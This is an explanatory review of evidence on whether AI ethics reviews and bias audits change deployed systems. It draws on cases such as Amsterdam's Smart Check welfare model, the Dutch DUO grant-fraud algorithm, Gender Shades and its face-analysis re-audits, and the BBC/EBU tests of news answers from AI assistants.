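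These habits can bias the results in either direction. Volunteers who care about ethics will make the industry look more aware than it is, while frustrated ethics staff may make it look more hostile. The researchers' questions also affect the answers. Ali and colleagues told people they were interested in organisational barriers, so it is unsurprising that participants described them.

Survey results are also hard to compare over time because the samples change. Suppose 30% of ordinary developers and 80% of responsible AI specialists test for fairness in both 2019 and 2024. If specialists make up 10% of the 2019 sample and, because they have become easier to find, half of the 2024 sample, the share of respondents who test for fairness would rise from 35% to 55% without any change in either group's practice.

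| Year | Specialists in sample | Share who test for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35% |
| 2024 | 50% | 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% |

A survey could show a rise of 20 percentage points even if no individual had changed their habits. This objection applies to one comparison that Deng and colleagues cite. A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found that more practitioners considered fairness important than in a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, but the two studies recruited people differently and asked different questions.

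Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence that attitudes changed than interviews with different people would be, though the shift may partly reflect three more years of work experience and the arrival of ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether the practitioners made different decisions. To learn about decisions, an interviewer could ask about the most recent launch that was delayed by a failed fairness test, since a specific case is harder to embellish than a general impression.

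### Two readings of rising adoption

On the optimistic reading, companies are at an early stage of a familiar process. They first hire specialists and write procedures, and the procedures gain force as staff learn to use them. Accessibility checks, for example, eventually held back releases. Practitioners also told researchers that managers become more willing to pay for this work when customers ask for it or a law is coming. A company that already has trained staff and working tests can respond to that pressure faster than one starting from nothing.

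On a sceptical reading, companies have become better at producing evidence of care. Deng and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague legal duties by setting up personnel procedures, and that courts accepted these as signs of good faith even where little else had changed. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict the same for AI. The review also covers a few studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where the law already forbids discrimination. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the training or support to do it properly.

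Adoption has probably risen, at least in large Western companies. The evidence includes new job titles and performance targets, which are concrete facts that people are less likely to misremember than their own attitudes. But the increase may be uneven. Balayn (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, found no standard across developers' concerns and practices, which suggests that no common professional routine has taken hold.

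The evidence that products have improved is much weaker. Most surveys would count a team as an adopter even if it completed its forms after finishing the product, as one team did in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. The 120 papers about competing priorities also give a reason to expect small effects, because finding a problem is of little use if nobody has time to fix it. There could still be some effect, since some problems take little work to fix once found, and routine testing should catch more of those.

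Most of the studies also concern models that classify or predict, such as software for hiring or lending. Deng and colleagues found much less research on generative AI, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose practices need study. A chatbot has no single selection rate to compare between groups, and its seller may have built it on another firm's model without knowing what data that model was trained on. Practitioners working on such products told researchers they struggled to define a fair output, so the routines companies developed for older models may not work for generative AI.

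## Organisations that put a system through ethical review

Interviews show what practitioners think a review achieved, but not what happened to the system. In a few cases, researchers or journalists have followed a review closely enough to compare the organisation's plans, the reviewers' findings and what the organisation then did. Even then, it is hard to work out what the organisation would have built without the review.

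### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people but catch more of the applications with serious errors, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

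Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw describe Amsterdam's precautions in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual factors. It used 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

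*Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's criticism, staff cut the number of factors in the model and removed age, but the council gave up on the project after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the project despite these objections.

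### The bias test and the correction

Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four definitions using results from the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the application didn't warrant an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
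|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

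This was a defensible choice, but it had a drawback. Going by the figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants didn't warrant investigation, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had made the second measure exactly equal, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it may have reproduced earlier caseworkers' prejudices. The city ran the same test on its current caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction.

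The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. For training, they reduced the weight of past cases that had warranted investigation if the person had a non-Western nationality, and increased it if the person had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that hadn't warranted investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

This is stronger evidence than a survey or interview, because the city kept both versions of the model and the reporters confirmed the difference. Without the bias test, the city would probably have tried out a much more biased model on real applicants. But the correction covered only nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city hadn't tested for bias against parents.

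### What the pilot showed

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, but in the pilot it was no better than they were at finding applications that warranted investigation. It also flagged more people instead of fewer, and its bias had reversed.

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
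|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low. More than half of the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but a low cut-off wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

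Part of the reversal may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the model made more mistakes than this, chance would be a less likely explanation.

The reporters' two accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the main article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the methodology, the model replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could compare the model's results only with those from earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

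The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

### Did the process work?

Amsterdam arguably did what a responsible organisation should. It decided beforehand that the model had to be fair and better than caseworkers, tested it on a limited number of people, and stopped when the model failed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

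The opposite reading is that the review failed, because the city followed nearly all the standard advice and still used a biased model on real people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He and the Participation Council objected mainly to using people's data to predict misconduct at all. A bias test can't answer that objection, because it applies even to a perfectly fair model.

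The evidence supports part of each reading. The approvals did not reliably predict how well the model would perform, but the tests led to changes in the model and gave the city grounds to stop. Politics also mattered, since officials in a city with less press attention might have given the team its extra year.

The project has changed little for applicants. Caseworkers again decide whom to investigate, though the city's own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has postponed a promised report on those biases several times. Its public entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it assesses applications better than staff do.

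### AstraZeneca's audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, published ethical principles for AI in November 2020. A year later, an outside firm audited how well the company was following them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the preparations and the audit, and interviewed 18 people.

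The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors reviewed sample documents and asked open-ended questions about how and why teams had built particular systems, but they did not test any AI models. One participant complained that the questions covered only basic assumptions and whether documents were complete, and couldn't see what this had to do with AI.

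Even deciding what to audit was difficult. One manager insisted that the team didn't do AI, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical methods. The company had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on each part of the business to help choose projects for closer review, and a manager could easily have steered them towards a well-run one. Staff also couldn't answer some questions about systems bought from suppliers because they had never seen the training data. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds only its own systems to a standard, it may end up outsourcing the risky ones.

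The audit affected what managers did even before it began. They talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures to show that they were following them. One interviewee worried that the audit was becoming the reason for the work. Michael Power saw something similar in British public services. But AstraZeneca already had about four full-time staff putting its principles into practice, so it might have introduced similar procedures without an audit, perhaps more slowly.

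Mökander and Floridi chose not to measure any effect on the AI systems. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral research, which he and Floridi disclose as a possible source of bias. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), covers two years at the company, but its authors include AstraZeneca staff who helped to build the programme it describes. The case is good evidence that an upcoming audit can get managers in a large company to act, but it does not show whether any patient or employee encountered a different AI system as a result.

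### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University reviews some AI projects before they start. American universities have ethics boards for research on people, but these boards consider risks to participants and not to society. In 2020 Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review for projects seeking money from its AI institute. Researchers must describe the risks their project poses to society, propose principles for reducing those risks, and explain how they will apply the principles in the project's design. The institute doesn't release the money until they have completed the review.

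Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report on the panel's first 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal. In 26 of the 35 small projects, they raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The panel asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

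One large project was an AI tutor designed to keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that the tutor could succeed by focusing on students who were unlikely to drop out and neglecting poorer students. It also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room, to test it with diverse groups, and to consult experts on educational equity.

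The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a project on detecting stress at work. It was concerned that employers could use the technology for surveillance. The researchers' first response dealt mainly with protecting the data, and they eventually promised to explain the system's privacy features in every paper they published. These explanations might influence other developers, but the promise did not commit the researchers to changing the design.

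In a survey with responses from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents thought the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University gives a margin of error from 37% to 77%. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't respond, the share for all 35 would be below 40%.

"Influenced" could also mean anything from a new sentence to a new project. Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, and four named a specific change they had made. One of them had reorganised an entire project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to give examples, and five reported no changes. The last thought the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data the researcher had already collected.

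Four specific changes among 16 people is a respectable result for a form of about a page and some written comments. Researchers who would never have volunteered for a review also went through this one because they needed the money. But Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what the researchers would have done without the review, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of one. The interviews took place before most projects had produced anything. Bernstein and colleagues helped create the review, though researchers from outside its staff conducted the interviews.

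Some AI conferences review ethics much later, when researchers submit a finished paper. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers on condition that the authors address ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of conference reviews looked at single rounds and didn't consider whether the reviews shaped the research. A late review can still improve how a paper describes risks, but by then the researchers have usually chosen their data and built the system.

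### Canada's assessments in use

Canadian federal agencies use scored impact assessments to determine how much oversight an automated decision system needs. By August 2024, they had published 22 of these assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The Open Government Portal includes one for a mental health benefit for veterans and another for software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination.

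These assessments cover only part of the government's use of AI. According to the OECD, officials who compiled a public register of federal AI systems in 2025 also drew on sources such as freedom-of-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The assessment is compulsory only for automated decision systems, while the register covers other uses of AI too, so the need for these extra sources doesn't show that departments broke the rules.

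A published assessment is also poor evidence of whether the score changed anything, because departments have to publish only the second of the two versions they complete. If a visa office dropped a risky source of data after a high first score, the published form would describe a system without that data. Researchers would need the first version to detect the change. They would also need the project's records, because a team can lower its score by answering the same questions more favourably.

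### The Dutch student-grant algorithm

For years, nobody reviewed the system that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used to score students for their risk of grant fraud. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

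The rule didn't mention ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents. It was known as early as 2010 that DUO staff mainly chose vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. DUO still didn't change its methods.

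Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, and the education minister immediately switched off the risk profile. DUO began choosing students to check at random. Two audits followed in March 2024, one by the accounting firm PwC and the other by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The audits came too late to have caused the shutdown.

The audits did help establish the scale of the problem. At first the auditors had no data on students' backgrounds, but the national statistics office supplied it in May 2024. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background high risk. Staff then chose which students to visit, and selected this group 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students the algorithm considered low risk, staff selected those with a non-European background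 1.8 times as often, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed much of the discrimination.

Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* also found that DUO had recorded more misuse among these students mainly because it had inspected them more. For example, if 5% of students in each of two groups cheat and inspectors visit 100 students in one and 600 in the other, they will find about 5 cheats in the first and 30 in the second. A model trained on those totals would rate the second group as more likely to cheat. Amsterdam's use of past investigations to train Smart Check carried a similar risk.

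After these findings, the government apologised to the students, and a court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid. The government repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed, and later set aside €80 million for compensation, half of it for administration. Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that about 10,000 students who had been fined or lost grant money will be offered €2,000 each. The journalists deserve much of the credit, but a court or minister would have found it harder to act on their reports alone.

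DUO might have found the problem itself, even though privacy law prevented it from collecting data on students' origins. Holstege and colleagues tested software that doesn't need such data. It sorts people into groups and looks for groups that an algorithm treats differently. It divided the students from 2014 into three groups. The algorithm had labelled 3% of the first group, 19% of the second and 50% of the third high risk. The researchers estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of these groups, respectively, had a non-European background.

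This is a useful warning sign, but it is less impressive than it looks because the software grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to score them, so it was bound to find large differences. Somebody would still have had to ask who the vocational students living near their parents were. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which developed the tool.

DUO is now building a new system, and the government has promised an independent review before it is used. A state commission on discrimination argued in 2026 that the government should stop profiling people altogether and check either everyone or a random sample, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. The Participation Council raised a similar objection in Amsterdam. Reviewers who start with a finished model are unlikely to seriously consider abandoning profiling.

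### Which cases become public

The Smart Check case is documented well enough to disprove, on its own, the claims that ethical reviews never change a system and that a model that passes a bias test will be fair in use. But we can't use such cases to estimate how often reviews work, however many we have, unless we know how the cases came to be published.

Independent evaluations of AI systems that governments use for employment and welfare are fairly rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026). The published cases in this section came about in unusual ways. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that Amsterdam released its files immediately because it was confident that its model was fair, while other agencies had resisted similar requests for months or years. AstraZeneca was funding one of the researchers to whom it gave access. Stanford's reviewers wrote about their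 own programme, and the DUO audits followed a national scandal.

Dramatic cases are also more likely to attract attention. Suppose 100 organisations review a system and ten cancel it. If journalists write about five of the cancellations and five of the other 90 cases, half the cases readers see will be cancellations, when the real rate is 10%. Successes can also go unreported, because a company that finds a biased model and fixes it before launch has little reason to tell anyone, and its lawyers may advise against it.

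## Outside audits of products and what changed afterwards

Once a product is on sale, outside researchers can test it without an invitation, publish the results, and repeat the test later to see directly whether the product has changed. The best-documented example is the testing of face-analysis software from 2017 and 2018. The error rates are now out of date, but researchers still cite the case as evidence that public audits work.

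### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that labelled faces in photos as male or female.

The photo collections researchers normally used for such tests showed mostly lighter-skinned people. In one, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product that got 35% of these women wrong and everyone else right would have an overall error rate of just 1.5% (0.044 × 35%) and would appear very accurate.

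Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the six types into lighter and darker. About 270 of the members were darker-skinned women.

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The worst product's error rate on darker-skinned women was closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to zero. Yet overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, which a company could have used to present its product as ready for sale. Poor photos don't fully explain the gap. *Gender Shades* reports separate results for South Africa, where the portraits were more uniform, and all of Microsoft's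 errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, before it named any of them, and made the names public in February 2018. Security researchers who find a flaw in software follow a similar procedure to give the maker time to fix it. Because three competitors were named at once, any company that did nothing also risked looking worse than its rivals.

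### The same test fifteen months later

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photos through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which *Gender Shades* had covered.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
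|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

Microsoft's software misclassified about four of the 270 darker-skinned women, down from about 56. IBM's error rate halved but was still about eleven times Microsoft's new rate. Buyers could also compare the companies' error rates, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Amazon's 31% with Microsoft's 1.5%.

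It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the audit. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The researchers had not shared their photos, but the companies could have collected the same portraits from the parliaments' websites and trained on them.

IBM, however, told the researchers that it had already been working on the problem for nine months, according to Quartz. Nine months before the public release was about May 2017, when the researchers were still running their first test. IBM released its new version after 66 days, compared with about 190 for Microsoft and Face++, which fits a project already under way. But a company facing bad headlines has a reason to say that it was already fixing the problem.

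The improvement was largest for darker-skinned women and close to zero for lighter-skinned men. This is weaker evidence of a direct response to the audit than it seems, because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Any general improvement in the software would have shown up mainly in the groups with the most errors.

IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. In the 2017 version, confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, so this rule would tend to exclude the people who were hardest to classify. The outside audit had a similar but smaller gap, because it left out any photo in which the software failed to detect a face. A product that often failed to detect darker faces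 would not have scored worse for it.

### What Amazon and Kairos can show

A difference-in-differences calculation needs two measurements of the unnamed companies, but nobody had run these photos through Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% when it was later measured. If it had been 50% in 2017, it fell by about 19 points without Amazon being publicly named, as much as Microsoft's did. If it was already 31% in 2017, the audit might account for nearly all of Microsoft's improvement.

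Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*. The audit had therefore influenced Kairos to some extent.

The results for Amazon and Kairos do show that the problem was not disappearing from the whole industry by itself. In August 2018 Amazon, which had plenty of money and engineers, was still selling software that misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving, but still conclude that the audit was much more effective for the companies it named. Their conclusion is plausible, but one measurement of the unnamed companies isn't enough to establish it.

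### Better on the audited task

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon because the 2019 study had named it. The audit, run in October 2019, also included Microsoft and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. It used photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin, and tested five tasks instead of one. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups, in percentage points.

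| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The accuracy gap between groups had almost disappeared at both audited companies on the task that earlier audits had measured. Microsoft's gap was one photo out of the 400 in each group. Clarifai's gap was about as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. But Microsoft's and Amazon's products were 29 points less accurate at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for the best group, and the earlier audits had not tested age estimation.

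Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors measure, as Goodhart's law would predict. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the age gap was not measured earlier and may have been shrinking too. Clarifai's age gap was smaller than Microsoft's, but Clarifai was right only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft. A product that does a task badly for everyone has less room for a gap.

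The sample was also small. Each celebrity contributed 20 photos, so one person whom the software always mislabelled would lower their group's score by 5 points, and four such people could account for Clarifai's entire gap on labelling sex. Software trained to recognise celebrities may also label them more accurately than other people. However, Clarifai could name 95% of the celebrities and still did badly at labelling their sex, so familiarity can't fully explain the other companies' success.

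A separate test by the US government's standards agency in 2019 supports the view that improvement on one task is weak evidence of improvement on others. It covered 189 algorithms, most of which check whether two photos show the same person or search for a person in a database. When comparing two photos, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. Such false matches are more likely to lead police to the wrong person than mislabelling someone's sex is.

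A company can also improve its score on a narrow measure in a harmful way. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photos on the image-sharing site Flickr. The photos' licences allowed public use, but the people in them had not agreed to appear in a dataset for face recognition. Raji and colleagues also question whether software that labels people's sex from their faces is worth improving at all, since it offers only two labels and excludes many transgender and non-binary people.

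Broader tests cost more, and auditors have to choose which of many possible harms to test for. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, point out that bias audits of language models still concentrate on prominent settings such as hiring. They gave AI agents invented identities that differed in race, gender or politics, and asked them to choose between two actions in everyday situations. They found 506 situations, across all 17 areas of daily life they examined, in which the agents' choices differed between groups. For example, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger.

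Alexander and colleagues deliberately searched for such cases and retried the situations that showed no difference, so 506 is not an estimate of how common bias is. Some of the 506 will be false alarms, but with 804 starting points and up to four attempts at each, chance alone would produce only about 150. An audit limited to hiring would have missed most of the rest.

### A repeated test of AI assistants

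Published tests of chatbots seldom have a proper follow-up, but one by the BBC does. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of how AI assistants answered questions about the news, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated it on a larger scale. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part. According to the German broadcaster DW, journalists scored the answers by the BBC's criteria without knowing which assistant had written them.

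In the first test, 51% of the answers had at least one significant problem, such as a factual mistake or a claim credited to the wrong source. In the second, the figure was 37%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 37% appears to cover only the BBC's part of the larger test, because the rate across all the broadcasters was 45%. The fair comparison is between the two BBC figures, an improvement of 14 percentage points. Comparing 51% with 45% would not isolate the change in the assistants, because the people asking the questions and the languages they used also changed.

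This is evidence that the assistants improved, but not that the BBC's test caused it. AI companies release new models every few months and have other reasons to want fewer mistakes. The tests named all the assistants they covered, so there is no comparison group, not even an imperfect one like Amazon and Kairos. The questions also have to change with the news, so the second set may have been easier.

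The average hides a large difference between products. Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives Gemini's rate as 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%:

(4 × 45% − 76%) / 3 = 35%

Google had by far the worst result in a test that named its product, even though the first test had also named it eight months earlier. Being named publicly evidently doesn't guarantee a good score in the next round.

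The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. In the foreword to their report, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their work, and bad results strengthen that case. Blind scoring limits how much this interest could have affected the comparison between assistants, but not how much it could have affected the journalists' overall strictness. The figures are also more than a year old, and all four companies have updated their products since. A press release from the EBU (2025) describes plans to look for ways to repeat the research regularly, which would show whether the improvement lasted.

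### Which audits have consequences

Most audits never get a follow-up, so their effects are much harder to judge. Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits done inside and outside universities, looking for documented consequences. They found that the effect of an academic audit is often unclear, and that academics rarely demand a particular change when they present their findings. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, about a third of the papers' summaries mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

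Audits by journalists had the greatest impact, according to the review. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured wealthy patients in cities. Civil society groups also got results, often in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping algorithm-determined cuts to disabled people's benefits.

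Birhane and colleagues attribute this partly to how specific an audit is. An auditor who names a company, describes the harm and asks for a particular remedy gives regulators and campaigners something to act on, and makes the company's silence easier to notice. They think these choices matter more than the technical details of the test. They also warn that a very specific audit can leave the wider problem unaddressed, as *Saving Face* found.

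When a company commissions an audit, it can choose what the audit covers. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, did this when it hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit one of its products. Critics said that the audit was too general to support any specific demand and that HireVue misrepresented its findings. HireVue did announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, which may have influenced the decision more than the audit did.

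The comparison between journalists and academics is not entirely fair, because the reviewers studied two of the best-known outlets for this kind of journalism but collected academic papers of all kinds. Comparing ProPublica's most famous investigations with the five most famous academic audits might show little difference. News organisations also tend to publicise the effects of their stories, while academic papers usually appear before anyone has had time to react. The evidence on specificity is more convincing because it fits cases from several fields, but nobody has tested it by publishing similar audits with and without a named company.

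The evidence on public audits also comes from a small circle of researchers. Joy Buolamwini co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and she and Deborah Raji both co-wrote the 2019 re-audit and *Saving Face*. Raji also co-wrote the review. Others can repeat their measurements, so this overlap is no reason to doubt them, but a researcher with no part in the first audit might have judged its influence differently.

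### When organisations drop the product

Some critics want an organisation to stop using a system, not improve it. For Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, the researchers studied 40 campaigns of this kind, using news reports, court documents and other public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms by the time of the study. They found that campaigns tended to go through six stages, though not always in order:

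1. **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists or that it may be causing harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by auditing the algorithm or requesting documents about its design.
3. **Dissemination:** they take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
5. **Decision:** the organisation repairs the algorithm, abandons it or leaves it alone, or a court or new law decides for it.
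6. **Death:** the organisation switches off the abandoned algorithm and deals with what it left behind, or fails to.

An audit belongs to the second stage, and Johnson and colleagues found that large audits of specific products were highly effective in leading to decisions to abandon them. Many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they later suspended the sale or use of face recognition. In June 2020, after widespread protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law. Each company had already reduced the error rates that researchers had criticised, or was working to reduce them. The protests probably influenced the timing more than *Gender Shades*, which was by then two years old, but the audit gave critics figures to cite.

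Press coverage could speed up a decision. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software to predict child maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the software. Court cases were much slower. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and patients, lawyers and journalists needed three years to end its use.

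Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether and how fast an algorithm was abandoned. Several concern how easily outsiders could learn about the algorithm and test it. Consumer products were abandoned faster than government systems because users knew they were dealing with an algorithm and could try it. Algorithms that other procedures relied on were harder to remove. When the Arkansas system ended, for example, officials had to quickly create another way of assessing patients. Critics had more success when companies answered them publicly than when companies settled the matter privately.

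The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues looked only at algorithms that somebody had already campaigned against, and chose cases with plenty of public documents. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. Press coverage may seem more influential than it is, because journalists are more likely to cover serious harms, which organisations would have more reason to stop anyway. Since few organisations explained their decisions, public sources may leave out motives such as cost.

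Even a successful campaign can have limited effects. Several American cities stopped using PredPol, software for predicting where crimes will happen, but its maker kept selling it to others. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm already in use did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it, such as rejections of job applicants. The British exam boards were an exception. After student protests in 2020, they replaced every grade that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments.

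## New York City's compulsory bias audits

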